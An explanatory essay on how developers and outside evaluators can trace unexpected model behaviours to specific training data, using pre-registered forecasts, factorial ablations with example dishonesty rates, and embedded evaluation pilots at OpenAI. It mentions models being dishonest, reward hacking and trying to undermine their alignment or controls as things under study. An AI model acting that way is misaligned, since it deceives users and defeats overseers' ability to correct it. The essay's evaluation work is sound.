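An evaluation can link an unexpected behaviour to a dataset only if the developer writes a forecast before training. The developer should give a copy to someone outside the team, so that nobody can quietly drop the forecasts that fail. The forecast should cover the skills that a change in the data might weaken as well as the faults it might cause. If Anthropic had predicted, before training Opus 4.8, that removing the business data would reduce dishonesty and make the model easier to scam, the results would have been a fair test of Anthropic's understanding.

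A search for unpredicted effects will always find some apparent changes if it covers enough behaviours. If a developer compares two identical models on 200 behaviours, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time, about ten behaviours will seem to have changed. The developer should therefore treat the first search as a source of hypotheses, then test each one with new prompts and newly trained models.

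The models being compared should differ only in the data under investigation. For Opus 4.7, this would have meant training four versions from the same starting point, with only the business data, only the adversarial-agent data, both, and neither. Suppose their rates of dishonesty were 14%, 6%, 15% and 5%, in that order. The business data would then account for almost all of the problem, and the developer could keep the adversarial-agent data and perhaps much of the resistance to scams. If the rates were instead 6%, 6%, 15% and 5%, most of the problem would come from the combination, and removing either dataset would largely solve it. Comparing only the model trained on both datasets with the model trained on neither would not distinguish these cases, because the rate falls from 15% to 5% each time.

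Each version also needs several training runs with different seeds. With five runs each, the design above requires training 20 models, which is too expensive to do in full for a commercial system. A developer could instead repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, then check the most important result at full size, because side effects do not always carry over.

To do any of this, outside evaluators need more than the finished model. They also need the training data, the order in which it was used, the reward scores and the model versions saved before and after each stage. Two agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 give outsiders more access than usual. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well its internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

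Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. One of their four questions, whether training rewards such behaviour, comes closest to testing the effects of data. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publish the conditions and limits of its work. Without that information, readers of a favourable report could not tell whether the evaluators had found no problem or had lacked the access to look for one.
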